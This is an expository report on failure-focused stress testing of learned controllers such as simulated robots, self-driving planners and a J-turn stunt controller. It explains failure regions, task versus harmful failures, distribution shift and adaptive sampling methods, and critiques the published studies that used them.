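# Stress-testing a learned controller where it has been seen to fail

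## Learned controllers, test scenarios and two kinds of failure

A learned controller is a computer program that operates a machine, such as a car or a robot arm, by a rule it learned in training rather than one a programmer wrote. At each step it receives observations, such as the position of an obstacle, and outputs an action, such as moving forward five inches. Engineers also call it a policy or control law, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes it as a mapping from observed states to control actions. The mapping is often a neural network with millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can find its weak points by reading the parameters. Engineers therefore learn about its failures mainly by running it.

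Testers usually run a learned controller over a broad range of conditions, and its failures tend to cluster in parts of that range. In failure-focused stress testing, they construct new conditions that put extra weight on or near the observed failures, then predict or measure how the controller performs there. They leave the controller unchanged, so any difference in results comes from the conditions.

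### Scenarios and conditions

A test run places the controller in one scenario. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) defines a scenario as one set of environment conditions and goals. The controller may choose a hundred actions during the run, but the run counts once and has one outcome. A few numbers describe each scenario. For a braking car, they might be the car's speed, the friction of the road and the distance to the vehicle ahead. For the simulated robot that O'Brien and colleagues tested, they are the speed of a moving obstacle, the time at which it starts and the robot's goal position. Each number is a coordinate, so the possible scenarios form a space with one dimension per number.

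Such a description is complete if it includes every variable that affects the outcome. A deterministic controller then always produces the same outcome in the same scenario. If the description of the braking car omits tyre wear, the same speed, friction and distance can lead to a safe stop one day and a collision another, so testers can give only a probability of failure for the scenario. O'Brien and colleagues assume a complete description. They think this assumption may hold in a constrained industrial setting, but say it fails once a controller moves into open, changing surroundings.

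The testing conditions are the probability distribution from which testers drew the original scenarios. The operating conditions are a second distribution over the same space, for some intended or imagined use. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a car's perception network that engineers train and test in Palo Alto and then deploy in Seattle. Engineers can get a fair idea of how often each kind of scenario occurs in either city from weather records alone, before anyone has driven in Seattle.

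As a toy example, suppose the scenario space has just two regions, dry roads and wet roads, and a controller fails in 1% of dry runs and 20% of wet runs.

| | Failure rate in the region | Share of testing conditions | Share of operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 1% | 95% | 60% |
| Wet road | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| Overall failure rate | | 1.95% | 8.6% |

The overall rate is the sum, over the regions, of each region's share times its failure rate:

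overall failure rate = Σ p(region) × f(region)

In testing this gives 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%, and in operation 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 20% = 8.6%. The controller fails more than four times as often in Seattle as in Palo Alto, although it handles each kind of road exactly as well as before. O'Brien (2022) writes a neural network's average loss in the same form, as frequency times loss summed over contexts, in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, a doctoral thesis with the same title as the earlier paper. A context that is rare in the test set therefore has little effect on the average loss, however badly the network does in it.

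### Success, task failure and harmful failure

So far "failure" has covered everything that can go wrong. O'Brien and colleagues separate three outcomes. A run is a success if the controller completes the task without causing harm. It is a task failure if the controller does not complete the task but harms nothing. Any run that causes harm is a harmful failure, even if the controller also completes the task. Each outcome has a probability under given operating conditions, and each probability has a name:

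- ML Dependability is the probability of success.
- Task Undependability is the probability of a task failure.
- Harmful Undependability is the probability of a harmful failure.

Every run has exactly one of the three outcomes, so their probabilities add up to 1. In a simulation, "harm" means violating a safety constraint that testers wrote down beforehand, such as a ban on touching the obstacle.

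The division resembles an older one in computer science. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish a safety property, which rules out a bad event, from a liveness property, which requires that a good event eventually happens. A single run can refute a safety property, for example if the robot collides with something, but no finite run can refute the claim that the robot will eventually reach its goal, because it might still arrive later. Tests of controllers therefore set a time limit, and a robot that has not reached its goal by then has failed the task.

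Two kinds of failure should be kept apart because a success score does not distinguish them, though a sensible operator would. For example, two delivery robots can both have an ML Dependability of 90%, but in the remaining runs one stops and waits for help while the other drives into people.

Success scores in robotics often leave out more than this, because many count a run as successful whenever the robot reaches its goal, even if it causes harm. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, a 2026 paper on household robots, points out that in a benchmark of household chores a robot can hit furniture or damage the object it is handling and still get full credit. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a run an "unsafe success". In its example, a robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. The robot moves the can, the bottle falls,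 and the goal checker records a success. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts runs into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. O'Brien's scheme counts both unsafe outcomes as harmful failure.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between task success and safety for vision-language-action models, which are learned controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They kept the tasks of two existing simulated benchmarks unchanged and added safety checks, including limits on contact force, the tilt of a carried object and the displacement of nearby objects. Fifteen controllers completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, but each broke at least one applicable limit in 18% to 28% of its runs. In the kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of successful runs broke a limit, depending on the controller. Ranking the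 controllers by safety instead of success also changed their order. GR00T-N1.7 had a success rate 24.8 percentage points above that of the older OpenVLA-7B, but a smaller share of its runs were safe (72.0% against 77.4%).

Some of these violations are mild. Moving a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres counts as one, and Fan and colleagues present their thresholds as proxies, not certification limits. The figures therefore show how often task completion and compliance differ, not how often injuries or breakages occur. A violation rate can also understate the danger. As Luo and colleagues note, a controller may rarely break a safety rule because it rarely acts, or because it fails before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. O'Brien's three probabilities reveal this case because such a controller has a high Task Undependability.

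### Failure regions and failure boundaries

The failure region is the part of the scenario space where the controller fails, or fails often. Task failures and harmful failures can occur in different parts of the space, so testers may want to map them separately. The failure boundary separates the failure region from the scenarios the controller handles. For the braking car, it might be a curve on a chart of speed against friction, with safe stops on one side and collisions on the other.

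In *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018) made such borders the target of testing. They argued that a run gives little information where the vehicle will almost surely succeed or almost surely fail, and more where a small change to the scenario changes the outcome. Mullins's dissertation, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (2018), contains the same work and illustrates the idea with a vehicle that must travel to a waypoint and then to a recovery point, past a single obstacle. The scenario is the obstacle's position, given by two numbers. There are four possible outcomes, depending on which of the two points the vehicle reaches, and each occupies its own patches of the map of obstacle positions. A boundary pair is two nearly identical obstacle positions with different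 outcomes.

The main study used a simulated underwater vehicle on a survey mission. Eighteen numbers described each scenario, including the start time, the positions of obstacles and the location of a no-go area. One search spread its scenarios evenly over the space, while an adaptive search used earlier results to choose scenarios where the outcome seemed likely to change. With more than 800,000 valid runs each, the adaptive search came about 10% closer on average to the boundaries between outcomes and found at least 50% more samples on the rarer boundaries. These results don't show how often underwater vehicles fail, because the researchers deliberately gave the vehicle poor decision-making so that all four outcomes would occur. The vehicle's control software was hand-written, but the method also applies to learned controllers because it treats the software as a black box and uses only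 scenarios and outcomes.

One boundary pair from this study shows the difference between the two kinds of failure. The two scenarios differed slightly in the time window during which the vehicle had to surface and transmit data. In one, the vehicle returned safely without completing its mission, which is a task failure in O'Brien's terms. In the other, the window was shorter, so the vehicle left to transmit earlier, which saved fuel and let it finish the mission. It then got stuck between the barriers and the no-go area, and as its fuel ran down it crossed the forbidden zone to get home, which O'Brien defines as a harmful failure.

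Boundaries are sharp only if the same scenario always ends the same way. When Mullins added random currents and errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position, repeated runs of one scenario could end differently, and the boundary became a band across which the probability of failure rises gradually. Later researchers have had to allow for this. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), which applies boundary pairs to learned driving models, reports that the testers ran the model three more times from each of the two states in every pair the search found.

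### Two types of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a controller is tested and those in which it later operates. The toy example contained one type, which statisticians call a covariate shift. Wet roads became more frequent, but the failure rate on them stayed at 20%. The other type is a change in what happens within a scenario. Suppose the cars in Seattle also have worn tyres, and the controller now fails in 30% of wet runs. The overall failure rate rises from 8.6% to 12.6%, with no further change in the weather.

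*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula that splits a total change in performance into these two parts. In the toy example, the formula first changes the weather and keeps the old failure rates, which accounts for 6.65 percentage points, and then changes the failure rates under the new weather, which accounts for another 4 points. The split depends on which change comes first. If the tyres had worn out in Palo Alto, where only 5% of roads are wet, they would have added just half a point. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this by comparing the old and new outcomes over one shared distribution, which contains only cases that occur in both settings.

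The type of shift also depends on how testers describe the scenario. If they add tyre wear to the list of numbers, worn tyres on a wet road become a separate scenario, and their arrival is a change in frequency. The distinction matters because testers can use old results to account for a change in frequency, provided that those results cover the scenarios concerned, but cannot use them to detect that the same scenario now ends differently.

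### Origins, and three questions for a test

Part of this vocabulary comes from functional safety, the engineering discipline behind standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Engineers in this field treat risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, so they have always needed to know which failures do harm. Their usual methods fit learned controllers badly. O'Brien explains that they link each requirement to a piece of code and test every branch of the program, which they can't do with a neural network. A newer standard, ISO 21448, is closer to the subject of this report. According to the National Academies, it covers systems that work as intended but meet a situation beyond their abilities. A controller in its failure region is usually in that position, with no broken part.

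If a controller fails once in 100,000 ordinary runs, a tester can expect to see only one failure in 100,000 randomly drawn scenarios. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) estimated that self-driving cars would need to drive billions of miles on real roads to support statistical claims about their safety. They instead used rare-event statistics to steer simulations towards accidents, then used the results to estimate the probability of an accident in ordinary traffic.

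A failure-focused distribution puts extra weight on or near observed failures, so its raw failure rate is easy to misread. If testers run 90% of the toy controller's tests on wet roads, it fails 18.1% of all the tests, but that rate mostly reflects how often they chose wet roads. Testers can use such a distribution to help answer three different questions, and what they should do with the results depends on which one they are asking.

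Some tests aim to find where the controller fails. One such task is falsification, which Corso and colleagues define as the search for any scenario that violates a safety property. They treat the search for the most probable such scenario as a separate task. Mapping the boundary between scenarios the controller handles and those where it fails serves the same aim. Testers may choose scenarios for this purpose however they like, since a collision counts as a failure regardless of how they found it.

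Estimating how often the controller will fail in use requires knowing the operating conditions as well as the test results. Testers have to correct for the extra failures they sought out. They do this by giving each result an importance weight, which is the scenario's probability in the target conditions divided by its probability in the test. For the toy controller in Seattle, the correction brings the failure rate from 18.1% back down to 8.6%.

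To find out how bad a plausible shift in operating conditions could be, testers state a range of distributions they consider possible and look for the one with the highest failure rate. If wet roads could make up at most 60% of driving, the toy controller's worst failure rate is 0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 20% = 12.4%. Testers get the 1% and 20% from test runs, but they have to judge the 60% limit themselves, because running the controller doesn't show how often roads could be wet.

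## Mapping where the controller fails

Before testers can put extra weight on the scenarios where a controller fails, they have to find them. The simplest way is a broad test, in which they draw scenarios evenly from the whole space, run the controller in each and plot the outcomes. O'Brien and colleagues did this with their simulated robot. Only three numbers define each scenario, so all the outcomes fit in one three-dimensional plot.

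### A robot, an obstacle and 100,000 runs

The robot starts at its base and can move up to 50 inches away from it. An obstacle crosses the scene from right to left with its lower edge 25 inches from the base, so a robot that stays short of 25 inches is out of its way. Three numbers define a scenario:

- v, the speed of the obstacle, from 0 to 10 inches per second
- t, the time at which the obstacle starts to move, from 0 to 10 seconds
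- y, the robot's goal position, from 0 to 50 inches

A run lasts 100 seconds unless a collision ends it early. Every second the controller moves the robot 5 inches forward or back, even after the robot has reached its goal. To succeed, the robot must reach or pass y and avoid the obstacle for the full 100 seconds. The controller has no action for standing still, so the robot can wait only by stepping back and forth, or by trying to back up past 0 inches, where the simulation holds it in place.

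The controller is a small neural network, with two linear layers and a simple nonlinear function (a ReLU) between them. O'Brien and colleagues trained it by Q-learning, a method in which a network learns to estimate the total future reward of each possible action, and the controller then takes the action with the highest estimate. The network receives the obstacle's position and speed and the robot's position and goal, but not the time. To imitate imperfect sensors, the researchers added random noise to the inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for v, 0.1 for t and 0.5 for y. The rewards were as follows:

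| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +30 |
| Colliding with the obstacle | −50 |
| Moving towards the goal, or away from it, before reaching it | +5 or −5 |
| Being below the obstacle, or in its path, before it has passed (per second) | +2 or −2 |

The researchers made the penalty for a collision larger than the reward for reaching the goal because they wanted safety to come first. Among the smaller rewards, however, they deliberately gave progress towards the goal more weight than avoiding a possible later collision.

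They then drew 100,000 scenarios uniformly from the three ranges. The controller succeeded in 90.35% of them; 4.18% were task failures and 5.47% were harmful failures. The two kinds of failure occurred under different conditions. Every task failure had an obstacle speed of 0.80 inches per second or less, and every harmful failure had a goal of 38.47 inches or more.

O'Brien and colleagues trace both to timing. The network had learned to let the obstacle pass before moving the robot forward. At 0.80 inches per second, an obstacle covers at most 80 inches in a run, and the robot ran out of time while waiting. It could easily have reached the goal before the obstacle arrived, but the controller had no clock and did not learn to distinguish this situation from one in which it should wait. In the harmful failures, the network had learned a bad trade-off between approaching the goal and avoiding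 the obstacle. O'Brien's thesis points out that most of these collisions were also avoidable, because the robot had time to keep clear and still reach its goal. The −50 penalty had not been enough to teach the network to do so.

### Limits and cells

The figure of 38.47 inches is the lowest goal at which anyone saw a collision, not a boundary between safe and dangerous goals. Goals from 38.47 to 50 inches make up 23% of the scenario space, and harmful failures make up 5.47%, so about 24% of the scenarios above the limit ended in harm. Whether the robot hits the obstacle also depends on when the obstacle starts and how fast it moves, and a limit on y alone leaves both out. Similarly, a slow obstacle does not always cause a task failure. Speeds up to 0.80 make up 8% of the space, but only roughly half of those scenarios were task failures, probably because a robot can reach a nearby goal without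 crossing the obstacle's path.

The limit is more informative on the safe side. With 100,000 uniform draws, testers can be 95% confident that harmful scenarios with goals below the observed limit make up no more than about 3 in 100,000 of the whole space, but they can't conclude that there are none.

To describe the interior of the map, O'Brien and colleagues divided each range into ten equal parts. This gives 1,000 cells, each 1 inch per second by 1 second by 5 inches, with about 100 runs in each. The two limits restrict the failures to at most 370 of these cells: 100 with the slowest obstacles and 300 with goals above 35 inches, less the 30 in both groups. Both limits fall inside cells (0.80 between 0 and 1, and 38.47 between 35 and 40), so some cells contain both successes and failures. In these cells, the average gives the failure rate but doesn't show which part of the cell is dangerous.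 With 100 runs, a rate near 50% is also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Dividing three variables into ten parts each gives 1,000 cells, which at 100 runs per cell takes 100,000 runs. Six variables at the same resolution would take 100 million. O'Brien and colleagues expect that testers will have to pick out the few variables that matter or pool similar scenarios. Testers can also save runs by using early results to decide where to test next.

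### A learned J-turn

In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a controller for the J-turn, a stunt in which a car reverses at speed, spins 180 degrees and drives on forwards in the same direction of travel. They ran the full grid as well as such a search, so we can check how much the search saves and what it overlooks.

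Their controller, G-Maneuver, produces a schedule of five phases (reversing, steering in reverse, counter-steering, accelerating and braking), with a fixed command for each phase and a condition for switching to the next. The two conditions that shape the turn most are the reverse speed at which steering begins and the change of heading at which counter-steering begins.

Azdam, Doma and Arab (2025), in *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers*, had developed the approach with agents built on a large language model, which revised the schedule after each simulated trial. They reported success rates of 90.11% for a sedan and 70.57% for a sports coupe, counting a trial as a success if the car ended within 10 degrees of a full reversal. The trials started from identical initial states, and the success rate includes trials run while the agents were still improving the schedule.

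Chandra Shekar and colleagues varied six things and simulated every combination once, 1,152 trials in all.

| Variable | Values | Why they varied it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, cloudy, fog, rain | Changes road friction |
| Wait before the start | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s | Changes how settled the car is |
| Reverse-speed threshold | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s | Part of the controller's schedule |
| Heading threshold | 75°, 90°, 105° | Part of the controller's schedule |
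| Time of day | Day, night | Should have no effect |
| Time recorded after the turn | 0, 5, 10 s | Should have no effect |

A trial passed if the car turned between 170 and 190 degrees while the controller was active and had stopped spinning and sliding by the time the controller handed over. Only 215 trials (18.7%) met the first condition, and 195 (16.9%) met both. In most of the rest, the car turned too little, and in 299 it turned less than 30 degrees.

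The researchers attribute nearly all of the fall from 90.11% to 16.9% to the test conditions, but two of their six variables are the controller's own switching thresholds. Changing those changes the controller, and half of the twelve threshold combinations produced no accepted trial in any weather. The best combination passed in 56.2% of its 96 trials. A quarter of those trials used the shortest wait, 0.5 seconds, and no trial with that wait passed anywhere in the grid, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension after the simulator placed it on the road. Without those trials, the best combination passed in 75%. A good part of the fall therefore comes from thresholds that nobody would choose and from failures at the shortest wait, which may be partly an artefact of the simulator.

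The effect of weather is harder to interpret. Acceptance was 20.1% in clear and cloudy conditions and 22.6% in rain, the most slippery condition, but only 4.9% in fog. The fog trials began with the car already rolling at 0.49 metres per second, so the lower rate may be due to the fog, the rolling start, or both.

The map also depended on the definition of success. The simulator's built-in score measured the change of heading over the whole run, including the time after the controller had handed over, and allowed an error of 25 degrees. By that score, the best setting was a reverse speed of 18 m/s with a heading threshold of 105 degrees, which had 54.2% success. No trial at that setting passed the stricter test. The car typically reached 158 degrees under the controller and coasted round to 180 after the controller had finished. But the built-in score also rejected 115 trials that the stricter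 test accepted, 73 of them only because of collision signals that the simulator raised while resetting the scene.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also performed two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper in an open parking lot, reversing at about 6 m/s, a low speed at which the simulation predicted that the car could complete the turn. It turned through 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within tolerance. The largest angle between where the car pointed and where it was going was 87.6 degrees, close to the roughly 85 degrees in simulation. But its peak sideways acceleration was only 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² in the two runs, compared with a mean peak of 17.0 m/s² in accepted simulated trials. The real car's body still rolled eight to eleven times as far as the simulated one. The lower speed explains part of the difference in acceleration, but a car that accelerates harder sideways should roll more, so the researchers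 suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

The controller succeeded in two cases where the simulator predicted success, but this is weak evidence that the simulator is right about the failures it predicted elsewhere. The mismatch in forces is another reason for caution, because whether the car turns far enough depends on the force its tyres can produce.

### Searching the grid with fewer runs

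Chandra Shekar and colleagues propose a search that uses bisection. Suppose the robot, with a fixed start time and a distant goal, fails when the obstacle moves at 0 inches per second and succeeds at 10. A tester runs it at 5. If it succeeds, the outcome changes somewhere between 0 and 5, so the next run is at 2.5. Each run halves the interval, and ten runs locate the change to within 0.01 inches per second. The same precision would take about a thousand evenly spaced runs.

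The J-turn search has four stages:

1. Test the corners, meaning every combination of the lowest and highest values of the ordered variables, in each kind of weather. This took 128 trials.
2. Wherever two tested points on a line through the grid have different outcomes, test the point halfway between them, and repeat until the two outcomes are in neighbouring grid points. This took 60 trials.
3. Test the middle values of all the variables, in case something happens in the interior that the corners do not reveal. This took 32 trials.
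4. Trace the safe zones by testing every neighbour of every accepted point, until tested points surround all of them. This took 411 trials.

The second and fourth stages repeat until they add nothing new. The researchers start at the corners because they expect physical failures at extremes, such as the highest speed or the earliest start. Mullins had warned against relying on that expectation, since a system can also fail under conditions far from the worst case.

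In the J-turn, for example, with a heading threshold of 90 or 105 degrees, the controller never succeeds at a reverse speed of 6 or 18 m/s but often succeeds at 10 m/s. Bisection between 6 and 18 m/s would never start, because the controller fails at both speeds. In this case, the other stages covered the speeds in between.

When the search was replayed on the stored results of the full grid, it stopped after 631 trials (54.8% of the grid) and had found 181 of the 195 accepted trials. Chandra Shekar and colleagues define the boundary as the accepted points with at least one rejected neighbour. Every accepted point in this grid meets that definition, so the search found 92.8% of the boundary. Choosing 631 grid points at random would have found about 107 accepted trials on average.

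The 14 trials the search missed form two sparse islands of success at a heading threshold of 75 degrees, twelve at a reverse speed of 14 m/s and two at 18 m/s. The search tested 36 points at the first speed and 32 at the second, and all of them failed. Random sampling has the advantage here, because 631 random points would have less than a one in ten thousand chance of missing all twelve successes in the larger island. The search overlooked safe conditions in this study, which does a tester little harm, but it could also overlook a small island of failures inside a safe region, which would be worse.

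A tester who ran only the search would not know about the islands. The researchers could calculate the 92.8% because they had run all 1,152 trials. The search scored perfectly on their other coverage measure, which counts how many values of each variable the tests have included.

The saving is also smaller than it looks. Time of day and recording time had no effect on the turn, so the grid contains only 192 different conditions, each tested six times. Testing every combination of the four variables that matter once would have taken less than a third of the runs the search used. Mullins measured how irrelevant variables hurt adaptive search by adding up to ten of them to an artificial test function with three real inputs. The share of samples that landed near a boundary fell by about 90%, to roughly what evenly spread samples achieve. When the search first estimated how much each variable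 mattered and rescaled the space accordingly, the share fell by only about 15%.

### Random sampling, grids and bisection compared

| | Runs needed | Effect of more variables | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | About 3,000 for a 95% chance of hitting a region that fills 0.1% of the space | None on the chance of hitting a region of a given share, but the map becomes coarser | Smaller regions, and the exact position of the boundary |
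| Full grid | Values per variable, raised to the number of variables | Exponential growth | Anything that fits between grid points |
| Bisection | About ten per boundary crossing to narrow a range a thousandfold | Many more lines to search, because the boundary is a larger surface | Regions between two points with the same outcome |

Random sampling is also the only one of the three that directly gives an overall failure rate for the testing conditions. If failures are very rare, it needs too many runs, so testers use the rare-event methods described in a later section.

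Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared grids with an adaptive method, GUARD, on a motion planner for self-driving vehicles. They used ten traffic scenarios with five variables each, such as a vehicle cutting in, and allowed 1,000 tests per scenario. A grid with four values per variable already has 1,024 points. GUARD instead fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the vehicle's smallest distance to a collision at untested points and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It chooses the next test where this score is highest:

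score = β × uncertainty − |predicted distance − pass mark|

The first term favours unexplored areas, and the second favours points near the boundary between passing and failing. The constant β, which Tu and colleagues set to 0.5, balances the two. GUARD correctly identified 58.9% of the failure region, while the grid identified 25.0%. Of the area GUARD classified as safe, 5.9% actually failed, compared with 18.9% for the grid. The grid did well with only one or two variables, because 1,000 tests then allow a fine spacing.

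Even so, GUARD missed about two fifths of the failure region. The comparison may also slightly overstate its performance. To run so many experiments, Tu and colleagues replaced the simulator with interpolation between stored results, which smooths the outcomes, and a Gaussian process works best on smooth outcomes.

Real controllers often behave less smoothly. Suppose a car passes an obstacle on the left with three metres to spare, but when the obstacle is moved slightly, the car goes right and collides. Its clearance drops from three metres to zero and skips the values in between, including the pass mark of one metre, so a smooth model can put the boundary in the wrong place. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, address this by learning only which side of the mark each run fell on. Their method spreads new tests along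 the current estimate of the boundary. They tested it on mathematical functions and physical simulations rather than learned controllers, and found that its advantage over other adaptive classifiers grew with the number of variables and the curvature of the boundary.

Adaptive methods also need many more samples as the number of variables grows. On Mullins's artificial functions, the best search covered the boundaries with fewer than 1,000 samples in two dimensions, but needed more than 10,000 to cover 90% of them in three. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) addresses this by splitting a high-dimensional search into two smaller ones that cooperate, and reports that this method found more varied parts of the boundary than random search or an ordinary genetic algorithm. Even a modest reduction in trials is useful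 on physical robots, where each run takes a person's time. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that choosing tests adaptively takes at least 20% to 40% fewer trials than choosing them at random.

Bisection is also less reliable when the same scenario can end in different ways. One unlucky run sends the search into the wrong half of the interval, where there is no boundary to find. Betti and colleagues assume that outcomes never vary, but they did in the J-turn tests. Each of the 192 conditions had six runs, and the number of accepted trials, 195, is not a multiple of six, so at least one condition must have both passed and failed. Testers can guard against misleading results by repeating each run near a boundary, but this reduces the number of runs that bisection saves.

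Many testers would therefore start with a broad random or evenly spread test, then refine the map. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) did this for a simulated robot arm with a scripted controller and eight variables. After 10,000 evenly spread runs, Kim looked at each continuous variable separately, kept the ranges in which the arm had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time, and ran 10,000 more tests in those ranges.

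Looking at one variable at a time can discard part of the boundary. On the J-turn grid, the same rule would keep only the reverse speed of 10 m/s, where the controller passed 48% of trials overall, and drop 6 m/s, where it passed 15%. Yet at 6 m/s with a heading threshold of 75 degrees, it passed 43.8% of trials. In Kim's tests, the same arm controller's success rate rose from 33.3% in the broad stage to 63.9% in the focused stage because the focused tests left out large areas where it almost always failed.

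## Choosing a test distribution that concentrates on the failures

Once testers have mapped the failures, they must choose how to distribute new tests. They can restrict a variable to the dangerous part of its range, draw it from a bell curve weighted towards the failures, or test a band around the failure boundary. They can also draw only scenarios in which the controller fails, or mix any of these with ordinary scenarios. Each option suits a different purpose, and the same controller can score very differently under each.

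### Cutting the range or leaning towards the failures

O'Brien and colleagues chose four new sets of operating conditions based on the limits from their broad test, which were goals of 38.47 inches or more for harmful failures and obstacle speeds of 0.80 inches per second or less for task failures. They intended condition 1 to be safe and condition 2 to be dangerous. In condition 3 they drew the obstacle's speed from a normal distribution to favour the slow obstacles that had caused task failures. In condition 4 they drew the goal from a normal distribution too. They drew the obstacle's start time from a uniform distribution in all four conditions.

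| | Obstacle speed v | Goal y | Share with y of 38.47 or more | Share with v of 0.80 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | Uniform, 0–10 | Uniform, 0–50 | 23.1% | 8% |
| Condition 1 | Uniform, 0–10 | Uniform, 0–30 | 0% | 8% |
| Condition 2 | Uniform, 0–10 | Uniform, 30–50 | 57.7% | 8% |
| Condition 3 | Normal, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Uniform, 30–50 | 57.7% | 13.6% |
| Condition 4 | Normal, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Normal, mean 35, standard deviation 10 | 36.4% | 13.6% |

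Calculating these shares doesn't require running the robot. Goals of 38.47 inches or more take up 11.53 of the 50 inches in the original tests and 11.53 of the 20 inches in conditions 2 and 3. In condition 4, 38.47 inches is about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, and 36.4% of a normal distribution lies above that point.

Cutting the range is simple and leaves the relative frequencies inside it unchanged. Condition 2 keeps 40% of the original space and every harmful failure, so the harmful failure rate should rise 2.5 times. But the cut removes any failures outside the range. Only 3.2% of the original scenarios combined a slow obstacle with a goal beyond 30 inches, yet 4.18% were task failures, so at least about a quarter of the task failures must have had nearer goals. A tester who used only condition 2 would miss these failures, which fall inside condition 1. Condition 1 is therefore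 safe only in the sense that the robot shouldn't hit anything.

A bell curve has no hard cutoff, so testers have to decide what to do with values that fall outside the possible range. O'Brien and colleagues clip them to the nearest end. In conditions 3 and 4, 6.7% of the speeds are drawn below zero and clipped to exactly zero, so the obstacle never moves. These cases make up half of the 13.6% in the table. If the researchers had redrawn these values instead, only 7.4% of the obstacles would have been that slow, slightly fewer than in the original tests. The curve therefore puts extra weight on the task failures only because clipping sets so many speeds to zero.

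O'Brien and colleagues describe the curves in condition 4 as focused towards the observed failures, but the curves are centred at 3 inches per second and 35 inches, both outside the failure regions, and the condition puts less weight on the harmful range than conditions 2 and 3 do. They also call condition 4 the most challenging to predict. They found that bell curves are harder to predict than uniform distributions, so a condition can be hard to predict without being the most dangerous.

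Moving the centre of the goals from 35 to 45 inches would raise the share in the harmful range from 36.4% to 74.3%. But clipping would then set 31% of all goals to exactly 50 inches. When failures lie at the edge of the space, as they do here, testers should use a narrower distribution or redraw values that fall outside the space.

### A band around the boundary

Mullins favoured tests near the boundary because their outcome is uncertain. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, turned this into a selection rule for simulated driving tests at Waymo. Their method, BAMS, fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and calculates p, the probability of failure, for every untested scenario. It measures the remaining doubt as

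doubt = p × (1 − p)

The uncertainty about a scenario's outcome, p(1 − p), is 0.25 when the probability of failure p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 90% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. BAMS chooses the tests with the largest expected reduction in average uncertainty over the operating conditions. It therefore favours common kinds of scenario with an uncertain outcome, and gives as low a priority to scenarios that are almost certain to end in failure as to those that are almost certain to end well.

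Sinha and colleagues applied the rule to 44,911 recorded stretches of driving and set the failure threshold so that 1% of them counted as failures. With a budget equal to 50 full simulations, BAMS ranked all the stretches by risk, and the top 5% contained 80% of the failures.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls an autopilot rational if passing a hard case implies passing every easier one. For example, a car that stops in time for a vehicle 30 metres ahead should also stop for one 40 metres ahead. If an autopilot is rational, a few tests at the critical edge cover the whole space. Learned controllers aren't always rational in this sense. O'Brien's robot can avoid a fast obstacle and still reach its goal, but it can fail when the obstacle barely moves and the robot has plenty of time to go first.

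Testing near the boundary can also miss the most severe failures. A car may touch an obstacle at walking pace in a scenario just past the boundary, but hit it at full speed in a scenario further past it. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares BAMS with a new method that aims for coverage as well as failures. The new method first picks scenarios unlike any tested so far. It keeps those where it predicts a severe enough failure, using results from a stand-in that is easier to run, such as a simulator, to improve the prediction. It then sorts the remaining scenarios into clusters and tests one from each.

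One of their systems was a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands for its forward, sideways and turning speeds. A run failed if the average error in speed exceeded 0.7. Each method had 30 tests, and the first ten were random. The researchers repeated the comparison with only two random seeds. The table shows the share of tests that reached each level of error.

| Error of at least | Coverage-aware method | BAMS |
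|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60% ± 10 | 50% ± 10 |
| 0.8 | 30% ± 10 | 30% ± 20 |
| 1.0 | 20% ± 10 | 0% |

The two methods found similar numbers of failures overall, but BAMS found none of the worst ones. Its tests gathered near the threshold, as expected from its rule. With 30 tests and two seeds, only the last row shows a clear difference. The "severe" failures are also less serious than the word might suggest. In those that Parashar and colleagues illustrate, the robot came close to one of the cardboard boxes around the test area, which triggered its obstacle avoidance, and it stopped. In O'Brien's terms that is a task failure, however large the error in speed.

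The researchers also tested a driving planner on scenarios from the nuPlan dataset, with 170 tests and four seeds. About 32% of the tests their method chose were failures, compared with 21% to 23% for random sampling, depending on the threshold. Their method also found more failures than BAMS, but the statistical model may partly explain that difference. Gaussian processes work poorly with as many inputs as the nuPlan scenarios had, which was 384 numbers each. Sinha and colleagues had described each scenario with 12 numbers and used a few dozen runs.

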